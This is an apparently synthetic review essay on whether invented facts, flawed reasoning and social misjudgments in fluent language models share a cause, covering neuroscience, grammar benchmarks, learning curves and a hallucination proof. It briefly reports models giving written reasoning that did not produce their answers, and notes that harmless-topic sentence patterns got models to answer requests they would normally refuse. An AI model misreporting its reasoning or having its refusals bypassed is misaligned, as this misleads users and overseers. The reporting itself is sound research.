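# Invented facts, false reasoning and social misjudgment in fluent language models: one cause or several?

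## What does it mean to separate command of language from thinking?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, an instruction or half a story, it produces words that plausibly come next. Current models' grammar is very reliable, but they also invent facts, draw conclusions that do not follow, and misjudge what people believe or intend. Whether these failures have one cause or several depends on how the models work, and the answer matters for repairing them, since a single remedy might be enough if they share a cause.

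A language model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, developers give it a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. The training program adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable, without checking whether the text is true.

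Developers then train the network further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of two answers is better, and the program shifts the network toward the kind they prefer. Developers also train it on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The network makes many attempts, and the program strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A reasoning model has learned, largely through this sort of training, to write out long intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps allow more computation on a hard question, and later steps can build on or correct earlier ones.

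### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Fluent language models have good formal competence but weaker functional competence. English speakers use formal competence to recognise that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, or that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not. Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language. The paper discusses four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it changes, and social reasoning.

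*Dissociating Formal and Functional Linguistic Competence in Large Language Models*, a talk by Ivanova (2023), illustrates the difference between command of language and thinking with two examples. Writing "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" requires grammar, because the verb must agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". If six birds were in a tree, three left and one returned, saying how many are there now takes arithmetic, and a drawing of the birds would pose the same problem without any words.

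Separating command of language from thinking guards against two mistaken inferences. The first is from "good at language" to "good at thought". It usually works among people, because fluent speech normally comes from someone who knows things and has reasons for saying them. Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone, relies on this inference. It has misled people since at least the 1960s, when users credited a very simple chatbot, ELIZA, with intelligence. The second inference is from "bad at thought" to "bad at language", as when a critic sees a model get a multiplication wrong and concludes that it has nothing to teach anyone about grammar. Mahowald and colleagues observe that each inference is the contrapositive of the other. The two are therefore logically equivalent, and one fluent system that reasons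 badly refutes both.

Refuting the claim does not establish how well any given model thinks. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of their day, up to GPT-4, to be near human level in English grammar and patchy in everything else. That judgment was about particular systems and is now dated, but the distinction between command of language and thinking does not depend on it. Nor did they claim that a machine that learns from text could never achieve functional competence.

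Functional competence is defined by exclusion. It covers whatever people need for using language that is not specific to language, including arithmetic, tact and knowing the capital of Peru. Because the category is so broad, classing invented facts, bad inferences and social blunders together as functional failures is no evidence that they share a cause.

### Three failures in good grammar

The sentence "Marie Curie received her third Nobel Prize, in medicine, in 1921" is false. Curie received only two Nobel Prizes, and nobody received the medicine prize that year. When a model presents a plausible falsehood like this as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

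False reasoning draws a conclusion that the premises do not support, as in "If the shop is open, the lights are on. The lights are on, so the shop is open." The lights might be on because cleaners are inside, so the reasoning is bad even if the shop happens to be open. The term also covers cases where the written steps are sound but did not produce the answer. For instance, a model might pick up the answer from a hint in the question, then write out a derivation that never mentions the hint.

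In the last example, Priya puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and while she is away Sam moves them to his coat. The sentence "When Priya comes back for her keys, she will look in Sam's coat" is wrong because Priya does not know that the keys are there. Psychologists call this set-up a false-belief task. Passing it takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute to other people mental states that may differ from one's own and from the facts. Social reasoning is the wider skill of working out what others know, believe, want or feel and acting on it. Mahowald and colleagues note that false-belief stories also require keeping track of where things are, so a wrong answer may come from losing track of the keys rather than from misjudging Priya. They also mention a control in which someone tells Priya about the move. The right answer then becomes the coat, and a model that has only learned the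 usual ending of such stories will get it wrong.

A proofreader would pass every one of these sentences.

### The evidence from the brain

The case for separating language from thought rests mainly on studies of people. In most people, a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere handles language. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes this network as supporting both the understanding and production of language, whether spoken or written, and as selective for language over other mental work. In brain scans, it responds to sentences but largely not to arithmetic, music or computer code.

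Other brain networks do that work. The multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes active during many kinds of effortful problem-solving, including mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles. A separate theory of mind network responds when people think about what someone believes. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people read short passages and picked an ending. The theory of mind network responded strongly when the ending depended on a character's belief, but not when the ending of a logically similar passage depended on a physical representation, such as an out-of-date photograph.

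Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, while studies of people with brain damage show which areas the task needs. The informative cases here are people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. They scanned healthy adults who were judging easy and hard syllogisms. The language areas responded about as much as they do to ordinary sentences, since reading a syllogism involves parsing sentences, but they responded no more to the hard syllogisms than to the easy ones. Activity there did rise reliably when people worked out a hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another, but the effect of ordinary language was more than four times as strong.

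They then tested two men, S.A. and G.S., whose strokes or other injuries had destroyed much of the left-hemisphere language areas. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had marked trouble working out who did what to whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". But S.A. found the rule in 19 of 25 number lists and G.S. in 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people of the same age. They also solved 25 and 26 of 30 items on a standard test of visual patterns with a missing piece, scoring 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

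Language can also survive when thinking is impaired. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) cites people who struggle to reason after brain damage yet seem to have full command of language. It also cites genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome, in which people can have an intellectual disability but close to typical language. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can still speak but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even in tests that use pictures.

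This evidence comes from only two patients, but such complete loss of language is rare, and milder cases would be weaker evidence because the patient might be reasoning with whatever language remained. Both men had also grown up with language, so their results do not show that a child could learn logic without it. Some studies of aphasia find that patients with worse language also reason worse. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas at the same time, which is a reasonable but unproven explanation of the correlation.

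More broadly, Drijvers, Small and Skipper suspect that the usual laboratory methods, which average data and subtract one condition from another, make language look more confined in the brain than it is. They suspect that studies of natural conversation will find it spread widely across the brain. Casto and colleagues think the two views are compatible. On their account, the language network processes the words, then passes material to other regions, which are not language areas because pictures and silent films engage them too. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, goes further and argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them. The cases of S.A. and G.S. make that hard to accept for logic, at least in adults.

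Kean and colleagues also found that number rules and visual patterns engaged the multiple demand network, while syllogisms engaged a different set of frontal and parietal areas. Reasoning in people is therefore more than one thing. This may matter more for language models than the study's more prominent result, because a model built like a brain would probably have several distinct ways to fail. Nobody designed language models that way, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) and later work directly examine whether their networks contain separate parts for command of language and for thinking.

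### Where the line blurs

Meaning is hard to place on one side of the distinction. Mahowald and colleagues count knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine as formal, but general knowledge about things as functional, because a person can also apply it to a picture. In Ivanova's talk, "The laptop bought the teacher" is a formal error because it breaks a restriction on what can be the subject of "buy". "The rabbit chased the fox" breaks no restriction and is merely unlikely, which a reader needs some knowledge of rabbits and foxes to recognise. A sceptic could fairly say that knowing laptops don't buy things is knowledge of the world too. Brain data don't settle the question either. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, the language areas were active when people made sense of events without words, yet two people with global aphasia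 (one of them the same S.A., judging by the initials) could do this without those areas.

Conversation raises the same difficulty. "Water!" can be a plea from someone dying of thirst or news from a hiker who has found a stream. Linguists call the study of intended meaning pragmatics, and they disagree about where it belongs. Mahowald and colleagues divide it between formal and functional competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places all of functional competence under pragmatics. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), the field's borders are so vague that people often see it as a wastebasket for whatever syntax and semantics leave over. Casto and colleagues, three of whom worked with Mahowald on the 2024 paper, now call the boundary between formal and functional competence "somewhat elusive", especially for meaning.

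Their answer describes what the language network does with meaning. It responds just as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog, so it seems to build an interpretation whether or not the result is sensible or true. They call this shallow understanding. Deeper understanding, on their hypothesis, happens when other systems receive that interpretation and construct a model of the people, objects and places involved. The evidence for this is clear for theory of mind and still thin for most other systems. But the distinction gives a workable test for the three failures, which is whether the way the words combine could supply the missing information. It could not reveal that Curie had two prizes, that the lights may be on in a closed shop, or that Priya was out of the room. The test works less well for irony and hints, which are understood partly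 through convention, so false-belief stories should get more weight than sarcasm quizzes when the question is about thinking. Mahowald and colleagues also define formal competence as whatever the human language network computes. A language model has no such network, so deciding whether one of its abilities counts as language or thinking always involves some analogy.

A different objection concerns the body's role in language. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) draws on construction grammar, a theory that treats a language as a stock of pairings between form and meaning. It holds that models have functional competence only as far as text can supply it, and that they lack whatever comes from a lifetime of hearing language with a body and among other people. Arbib and Cuccio (2026), in *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, treat embodiment as a matter of degree, with "grasp" and "milk"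 close to bodily experience and "justice" and the number 23,804,353 far from it. They also reject the claim that large language models mirror the brain's language system.

Casto and colleagues agree that human understanding goes far beyond the statistics of words, but consider the evidence for bodily simulation during reading unsettled, since some effects depend heavily on the task and others have failed to replicate. Mahowald and colleagues add that people pass on much of their knowledge through language, so a learner with only text could in principle acquire much of it. The gradient that Arbib and Cuccio propose also narrows the objection. The date of a prize and the validity of an inference sit near its abstract end, where a body should matter least. A body may matter more in social life, since Arbib and Cuccio count rage, flight and caregiving among the basics of embodiment. If the lack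 of a body were the main problem, a model's errors should cluster around physical and emotional matters and become rarer toward logic, a prediction that can be tested.

### What a dissociation can prove

Two abilities dissociate when one fails and the other stays intact. A model that writes perfect English but cannot tell a valid syllogism from an invalid one shows a single dissociation. This doesn't prove that the two abilities are separate, because the failed task may simply be harder. A phone with a weak signal can send a text message but cannot hold a video call, even though both use the same mast.

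A double dissociation adds the reverse case. Suppose model X is reliable on facts and poor at logic, while model Y is good at logic and invents facts. Then neither task is harder for every model. If a single quantity r, such as general capability, drove both scores, and each score rose with r, then X's better score on facts would mean that X had more r, and X could not do worse than Y on logic. X does do worse on logic, so at least one of those two assumptions is false.

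A single quantity can still underlie two scores that move in opposite directions, because one setting can help one score and harm another. A model's readiness to answer could be such a setting. If it is raised, the model will get more questions right but also state more falsehoods, so its score for right answers will rise while its score for avoiding falsehoods falls. Kadlec and van Rooij, who build on a framework by Dunn and Kirsner, discuss a stronger pattern called reversed association, in which two scores move together across some comparisons and in opposite directions across others. This pattern implies at least two processes, because a single quantity can't produce it if raising that quantity always moves a given score the same way.

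"At least two" is still a modest conclusion. Chater imagines two abilities whose machinery overlaps almost completely, except that each also uses one tiny component of its own. If damage occasionally hit just one of these components, the first in some patients and the second in others, the patients would show a textbook double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater examined the inference from double dissociation by training small artificial neural networks on two tasks and then damaging them. In language models, crossed results can show that two failures do not have exactly the same causes, but they leave open how much the causes overlap.

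Failures that occur together prove even less. Kean and colleagues prefer dissociations to associations because a stroke can damage two neighbouring systems at once. Similarly, a new generation of models is usually trained with more data, more computation and better methods, so its rates of invented facts, bad inferences and social blunders may all fall even if these failures are unrelated.

### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

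A wrong answer may mean that an ability is missing, or that something prevented its use. Kean and colleagues faced this problem when they planned their tests, so they gave syllogisms only to the healthy volunteers and tested S.A. and G.S. with numbers and shapes. A man who cannot parse a sentence will fail a verbal logic test however well he reasons. A model's failure can be just as uninformative when a question has an odd format or the instructions leave no room for intermediate steps.

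Success can also mislead, because the test items may have been in the training text, or the right option may share more words with the question than the wrong ones do. Mahowald and colleagues therefore ask for varied tasks and wordings, and for a record of whether developers trained the model on the task itself. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have contrasted competence, what a speaker knows, with performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Mahowald and colleagues do not intend that contrast when they use the word "competence", since they think the two are often hard to separate in both people and machines.

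To find the cause of a false statement, it helps to know whether the model lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it. If a model answers that Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes, it may never have learned how many she won, in which case its mistake was to answer. Or it may have learned the number and would have given it if the question had been worded differently. More training text would help only in the first case.

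### What would count as one cause, or several

All of these models were first trained to predict the next word, so in a loose sense the three failures share a cause. But that training also contributes to the models' correct answers, so it can't by itself explain why a model goes wrong in one case and right in a similar one. A useful explanation has to account for that difference, and it should also predict errors that nobody has looked for yet.

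Several findings would favour a single cause of that kind. Switching off one small part of a network might change the rates of all three failures while leaving grammar and other skills alone. Training against invented facts might also reduce bad inferences and social misjudgments, without any practice on them. Among models of equal general capability, those that invent more facts might also reason worse and misread people more often. Evidence for separate causes would include crossed results between models, such as one model inventing fewer facts than another but reasoning worse, and remedies that reduce one failure but leave the others unchanged or make them worse. It would also include finding that the failures involve separate circuits, which are small sets of internal parts that each carry out a particular task.

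The failures may also partly share a cause, and some versions of this idea are specific enough to test. Following Priya's story requires keeping track of where the keys are, and a long derivation requires keeping track of what earlier steps established. Recalling how many prizes Curie won requires neither. If the shared weakness were poor tracking of a changing situation, bad inferences and false-belief errors should rise and fall together, while invented facts should vary independently.

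## How good is the models' grammar, and does it develop separately from the rest?

Linguists usually test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, with one acceptable and the other not. BLiMP, the best-known collection, has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, and each set isolates one point of word form, sentence structure or meaning. One of its pairs is "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The second is wrong because "hat" has to move to the front of the question with "whose".

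The tester does not ask the model anything, but runs both sentences through it and, for each one, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word n | words 1 to n − 1)

The model gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. Its score is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give about 0.5.

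The pairing matters because a sentence's probability depends on much besides grammar. Long sentences are less probable than short ones, and sentences about hats are more probable than sentences about sextants, so an ungrammatical sentence on an everyday subject can be more probable than a grammatical one on a rare subject. If a sentence expresses a single message, its log probability is roughly the log probability of the message plus the log probability of the wording given that message. The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so the difference in their log probabilities mostly reflects the wording.

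Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, developed this kind of argument and tested it on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. Differences in probability within pairs tracked people's judgments, but probability alone was poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that weren't paired. A high BLiMP score therefore means that a model gives the right form a higher probability than a specific wrong one, not that its probabilities can sort a mixed set of sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical.

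### The dispute over asking

Another way to test grammar is to ask the model whether a sentence is correct. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy, absence of response stability, and a yes-response bias* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada did this with two versions of GPT-3 and the ChatGPT of the time. They used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each of eight grammatical phenomena, and asked each question ten times. The models did better than chance on the grammatical sentences, to varying degrees, but worse than chance on the ungrammatical ones. They also changed their answers between repetitions and tended to answer "yes". Eighty people who took the same test did far better, and the researchers concluded that such models were no basis for a theory of human language.

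Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) that the method of asking was at fault. They took the same 80 sentences, compared the probabilities the models gave to the sentences in each pair, and found high accuracy. The models' preferences also followed finer variation in people's judgments. Hu and Levy had already found, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), that models generally did worse when asked about language than when researchers read the answer from their probabilities.

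A bias towards answering "yes" can make a model's grammar look worse than it is. Suppose a model is asked whether sentences are grammatical, and it answers "yes" to 90% of the grammatical ones and 70% of the ungrammatical ones. It is wrong about most of the ungrammatical sentences. But it says "yes" to them less often, so its answers must depend on some difference between the two kinds.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that the reply applied a double standard, because the people in the experiment had to answer a question and their word probabilities were never measured. This complaint is reasonable if the aim is to compare a model with a human informant, but it has less force if the aim is to find out whether the model has formal competence. Answering "Is this sentence grammatically correct?" takes more than grammar. The model has to apply the idea of correctness to a quoted sentence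 and give a verdict, which means using language to report on something, in this case language itself. The 2023 result may well have been a failure of functional competence, even though the task was about grammar.

The dispute is now mostly out of date, because later models closed most of the gap even when tested by the critics' own method. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), Dentella, Günther and Leivada put similar questions to GPT-4, which scored 80% against 76% for people. Some of the old pattern remained, since GPT-4 did better than people only on the grammatical sentences and was slightly more likely to change its answer when a question was repeated (12.5% against 9.6%). GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations behind the models of late 2026.

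Critics had meanwhile turned from grammar to meaning. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), by Dentella, Leivada, Gary Marcus (a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models) and others, tested seven models with comprehension questions about short texts made of common constructions. It reported accuracy at chance level and unstable answers, against a baseline of 400 people. Failing to say what a sentence implies is a different fault from preferring an ungrammatical sentence. The probability tests give better evidence about grammar, and their results favour the models.

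### What a model learns first

If grammar is separate from a model's other abilities, the model might also learn it at a different time. Checking this requires snapshots of a network at many points during training, which a few developers of smaller models have published. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations*, used ten snapshots of OLMo-2 7B, a model with seven billion adjustable numbers, taken from one billion to about four trillion tokens into training.

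They ran BLiMP on each snapshot, along with Zorro, a similar collection that uses only words a six-year-old would know. To find out whether any change was specific to language, they built two more sets of pairs, scored the same way. One set contained sums, such as "36 × 41 = 1,476" against "36 × 41 = 1,486". The other paired a properly nested string of brackets with a version in which some neighbouring brackets were swapped. Scores on the two grammar tests rose abruptly at around ten billion tokens, but scores on the sums and brackets did not follow the same curve.

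The model's own writing changed at about the same time. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier had each snapshot continue ten short openings, including "Bob went" and "Once upon", five times each. A second model, trained on more than 10,000 sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, then scored every sentence. The writing became grammatically acceptable between about 5 and 13 billion tokens, at most roughly a third of one percent of the text the model would eventually read. This is still slow compared with a child. At the usual rate of about 1.3 tokens per word, ten billion tokens is over 70 times the roughly 100 million words a child has met by age 13, though a child also has people to talk to and things to look at.

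Tests of mathematics, world knowledge and common sense followed another course. They included school word problems, multiple-choice science questions, a choice of what happens next in an everyday scene, and sentences in which the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. To compare the curves, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier fitted an S-shape to each:

y = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−β(x − x₀)))

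Here x is the logarithm of the number of tokens seen, x₀ is the midpoint of the rise and β is its steepness. The functional tests differed from the grammar tests in both midpoint and steepness, and scores on them kept improving long after the prose had become well formed. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar order in *From language to cognition* (2025), with formal competence developing before functional competence.

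The study was mainly about the brain, and its brain data support the timing more strongly than test scores alone could. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used each snapshot's internal activity to predict brain scans of people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. As training went on, the predictions became more accurate for the left hemisphere, which is dominant for language in most people, than for the right. This difference emerged together with grammar and did not track progress in arithmetic, world knowledge or common sense. Two models from another family, Pythia, gave the same result on the grammar, arithmetic and brackets tests.

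The comparison with French and Chinese is the most informative. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English text, so its French and Chinese grammar developed later and more slowly. The left-hemisphere lead also appeared late for French and Chinese listeners. General progress in training cannot explain why the lead appeared at different times in different languages, because the network and its training were the same for all of them. Still, the evidence is only that grammar and the left-hemisphere lead rise together, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that syntax alone makes a model's activity resemble the brain's. Earlier work had found that changing a sentence's content reduced the resemblance more than changing its form.

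The bracket test complicates the use of this learning order as evidence for separate abilities, because it is non-linguistic, yet the network learned it well before grammar. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest that the network may have learned a general ability to continue patterns, or that it could recognise the faulty strings from impossible adjacent pairs such as "{ )". When a network learns a test may therefore depend as much on the shortcuts the test allows as on the faculty it was meant to measure.

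Grammar could also come first because text gives a model more practice in it. Nearly every sentence uses word order and agreement, while a particular fact may appear in only a few documents. A single learning process that picked up frequent patterns before rare ones would produce the same sequence. Scoring also contributes. If a word problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p⁵. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the score from about 3% to 33%, so steady progress on the steps looks like a late, sudden gain. Scoring cannot explain the whole difference, since the sums were presented in pairs like the grammar items and their curve still differed from grammar's.

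### A small gap in small models

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) compared six fully trained Pythia models with between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Grammar scores on BLiMP were 0.744 at 160 million parameters, 0.805 at 410 million and 0.824 at 1.4 billion, so the gains were shrinking. The functional score averaged tests of physical common sense, keeping track of a situation, and spotting absurdities. It levelled off later than the grammar score and stayed below it, reaching 0.757 in the largest model.

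That leaves a gap of 0.067, which Saldaña Ulloa calls modest. The study used its own templated questions to test situation tracking and had no human score for comparison. The difference between two test scores is also a doubtful measure of how far apart two abilities are, because a harder set of grammar pairs would have shrunk or reversed the gap. The shapes of the two curves are better evidence.

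The same study found no sign that improvement at predicting text diverges from improvement at functional tasks as models grow. The models that predicted text more accurately tended to have higher functional scores (an absolute correlation of 0.68), but with only six models this could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the idea that the two diverge, but did not claim that they rise together.

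Models this small can show that next-word prediction alone is enough to produce good grammar, since they had no later training on human preferences or on problems with checkable answers. Their published snapshots also let researchers watch the order in which abilities appear. But these results don't establish how wide the gap between grammar and other abilities is today. Leading developers now put much of their effort into training on mathematics and code, which is aimed at functional competence, and the resulting models handle problems far beyond anything in these tests. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's trouble with physical common sense is no guide to whether these newer models struggle with it too. The tests also didn't cover the failures that matter most here. Picking the likelier of two endings is very different from inventing a prize for Marie Curie when no options are given, and none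 of the tests involved a character with a false belief.

### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

Abilities that develop at different times may still interfere with each other in use. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case involving syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. Much of the text that developers use to teach models to follow instructions comes in sets, with all the questions on a subject phrased in much the same way. A template then becomes a clue to the subject, which narrows down the answer.

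A model that has linked a grammatical pattern to geography may answer "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but means nothing. The researchers trained OLMo-2 models of several sizes on artificial data that tied particular patterns to particular subjects, then altered the questions. The models often still gave the original answer when the researchers kept the pattern but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words, and often failed when the pattern changed but the meaning stayed the same.

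They then found the same behavior in OLMo-2 7B, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, which other people had trained, by testing them on part of a widely used collection of instructions. Because of this behavior, OLMo-2 and GPT-4o answered some requests they would normally refuse when the researchers attached a sentence pattern associated with harmless subjects.

This habit affects how to interpret both kinds of test. A model that answers "France" because of the pattern gets the original question right, so its score for knowledge of the world partly measures knowledge of phrasing. When the pattern misleads the model, its knowledge of form causes a functional error, unlike in an ordinary dissociation, where the intact ability only survives the loss of the other. The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the artificial data linked pattern and subject unusually tightly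 and real instructions are more varied.

A failed experiment in *Reading Without a Reader* shows why other attempts to demonstrate entanglement need more caution. Saldaña Ulloa tested whether a model's comprehension and production of a word form break down together by switching off parts of the network one at a time and measuring how far each score fell. The comprehension score was a − b, where a is the log probability of the correct form and b is that of a competitor. The production score was a − c, where c is the log probability of the continuation the model rated most likely. The two scores did fall together, but both contain a, and changes in a alone accounted for 96% of the variation in damage to production and 57% of the variation in damage to comprehension. Removing the shared term reduced the association by about two thirds, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the finding.

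Anyone who uses probabilities to score one set of sentences for both grammar and truth faces the same problem. Shaib and colleagues avoided it by changing the pattern and the meaning separately and looking at the models' answers.

### Why fluent errors are hard to notice

A person's prose is some guide to what they know, which is why careless grammar in a letter from a supposed bank is a useful warning. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of writers who know a subject produce clean prose about it, and 45% of writers who don't. Clean prose then doubles the odds that the writer knows the subject. A language model writes clean prose almost every time, whether its statement is true or false. If the rate is 99% in both cases, clean prose doesn't change the odds that the statement is true, and a reader who still treats it as evidence will trust the model too much.

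In a 2026 experiment, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared how style and accuracy affect users' ratings of chatbots. The university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Users may have noticed the errors and marked the eloquent chatbot down for them, but liked its manner enough to roughly offset the penalty.

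An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar separates the two influences better, because every participant received wrong information and only the style varied. McVerry (2026) describes it in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each of the 477 participants asked one question of what they believed was a new health assistant, which was either highly conversational or less so. People who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was as absurd as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar varied the chatbot's tone but not its grammar, so the result shows that tone can add to belief, but not how much that belief depends on correct sentences.

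Readers have other ways to judge a source, such as asking who wrote it. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty for them. Part of the difficulty is that a chatbot's manner stays much the same whether or not it handles the subject well. A human expert speaking outside their field will often hesitate or get the jargon slightly wrong, and a listener can notice that.

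Some of the three failures are easier to spot than others. A reader can catch the false claim about Curie's third Nobel Prize only by already knowing the facts or looking them up. A bad inference is visible in the text. A careful reader can notice that the lights might be on in a closed shop, although smooth prose gives little reason to read carefully, and even close reading won't reveal that the stated steps did not produce the answer. Social misjudgments fall in between. The story about Priya's keys contains everything a reader needs to catch the mistake, but someone asking for advice about a colleague may be relying on the chatbot because they can't tell what the colleague thinks.

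Looking things up helps, if people do it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking it, which some were required to use and others could choose to use. Nearly half of those given the choice checked. The icon alone was not enough, and McVerry reports that trust fell only among participants who clicked to check.

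## Why does training lead models to invent facts?

A model trained on the web will repeat some of its falsehoods, but it would invent facts even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simplified version of pretraining in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also argued that the usual way of grading models discourages the obvious remedy, which is to say "I don't know". Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

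In their standard example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

### From writing statements to sorting them

Kalai and colleagues base their proof on the idea that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They make this precise by using a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid, then relating its classification errors to the errors it makes when writing.

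The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set of valid texts, V, and a set of errors, E. The numbers of texts in these sets are |V| and |E|. Training text comes from a source with probability distribution p, which gives every error a probability of zero. The trained model has distribution p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the texts in E, which is how often the model produces an error when it writes freely.

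For the sorting task, a tester tosses a coin. On heads, the tester draws a valid text from p, and on tails an error from E, with every error equally likely. If the model gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The share of texts that this rule sorts wrongly is err_iiv, where the letters stand for "is it valid". The result is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

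The last symbol, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces texts that the rule accepts and how often the training source does.

The proof treats the rule's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error. The tester draws that particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), so accepting it adds that much to err_iiv. The model gave the same error a probability above 1/|E|, so the error adds more than twice as much to err.

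The valid texts that the rule rejects add half of their probability under p to err_iiv. The model must produce low-probability texts about as often as the source does, to within δ. The model gives each valid text below the cutoff a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all of them together make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. The rest of its low-probability output must be errors.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose the source states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned that each person has a birthday but none of the dates. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model spreads its probability evenly, so each statement gets 1/365,000, just under the cutoff of 1/364,000. The rule therefore rejects everything and is wrong about the valid half of the test cases, so err_iiv is 0.5. Because it accepts nothing,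 δ is zero. The bound is then an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.73%. If the model had learned every date, err_iiv would be zero and the bound would allow an error rate of zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove the same inequality for models that answer questions, but with a different fraction. They replace |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

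### Why pretraining leaves little room for "I don't know"

In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of the four, gives a rough version of the theorem: a model that can't tell valid from invalid will hallucinate. He immediately adds that this can't be true, because a model could say "I don't know" every time. The δ term accounts for that case. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 5% of the training texts and 100% of a model's output. Then δ is the difference, 0.95. Twice err_iiv is also 0.95, so the two terms cancel.

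Such a model would be terrible at predicting text, and pretraining rewards good prediction by minimising the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts. If the model gave the texts above the cutoff too much probability in total, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would lower that average, so training would not have reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the average with respect to that factor. The slope is zero at a minimum, so δ should be small in any network flexible enough to make this adjustment.

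A small δ is a weak form of calibration. δ measures the match between the model's output and the training text, not whether the model can distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't. Adding honest refusals to the training text would therefore not solve the problem, because people write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know. Suppose they answer a certain question 90% of the time and decline 10% of the time. Even if the correct answer never appeared in its training text, the calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct in their proof declines 10% of the time and picks an answer at random the other 90%.

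### Facts that appear only once

A model can get some statements right without having read them, because they follow from a pattern. Few people have ever written that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, but it follows from the rule for comparing decimals. A stranger's birthday, however, can't be worked out from their name. For arbitrary facts like this, a simple count over the training text gives a lower bound on the model's errors.

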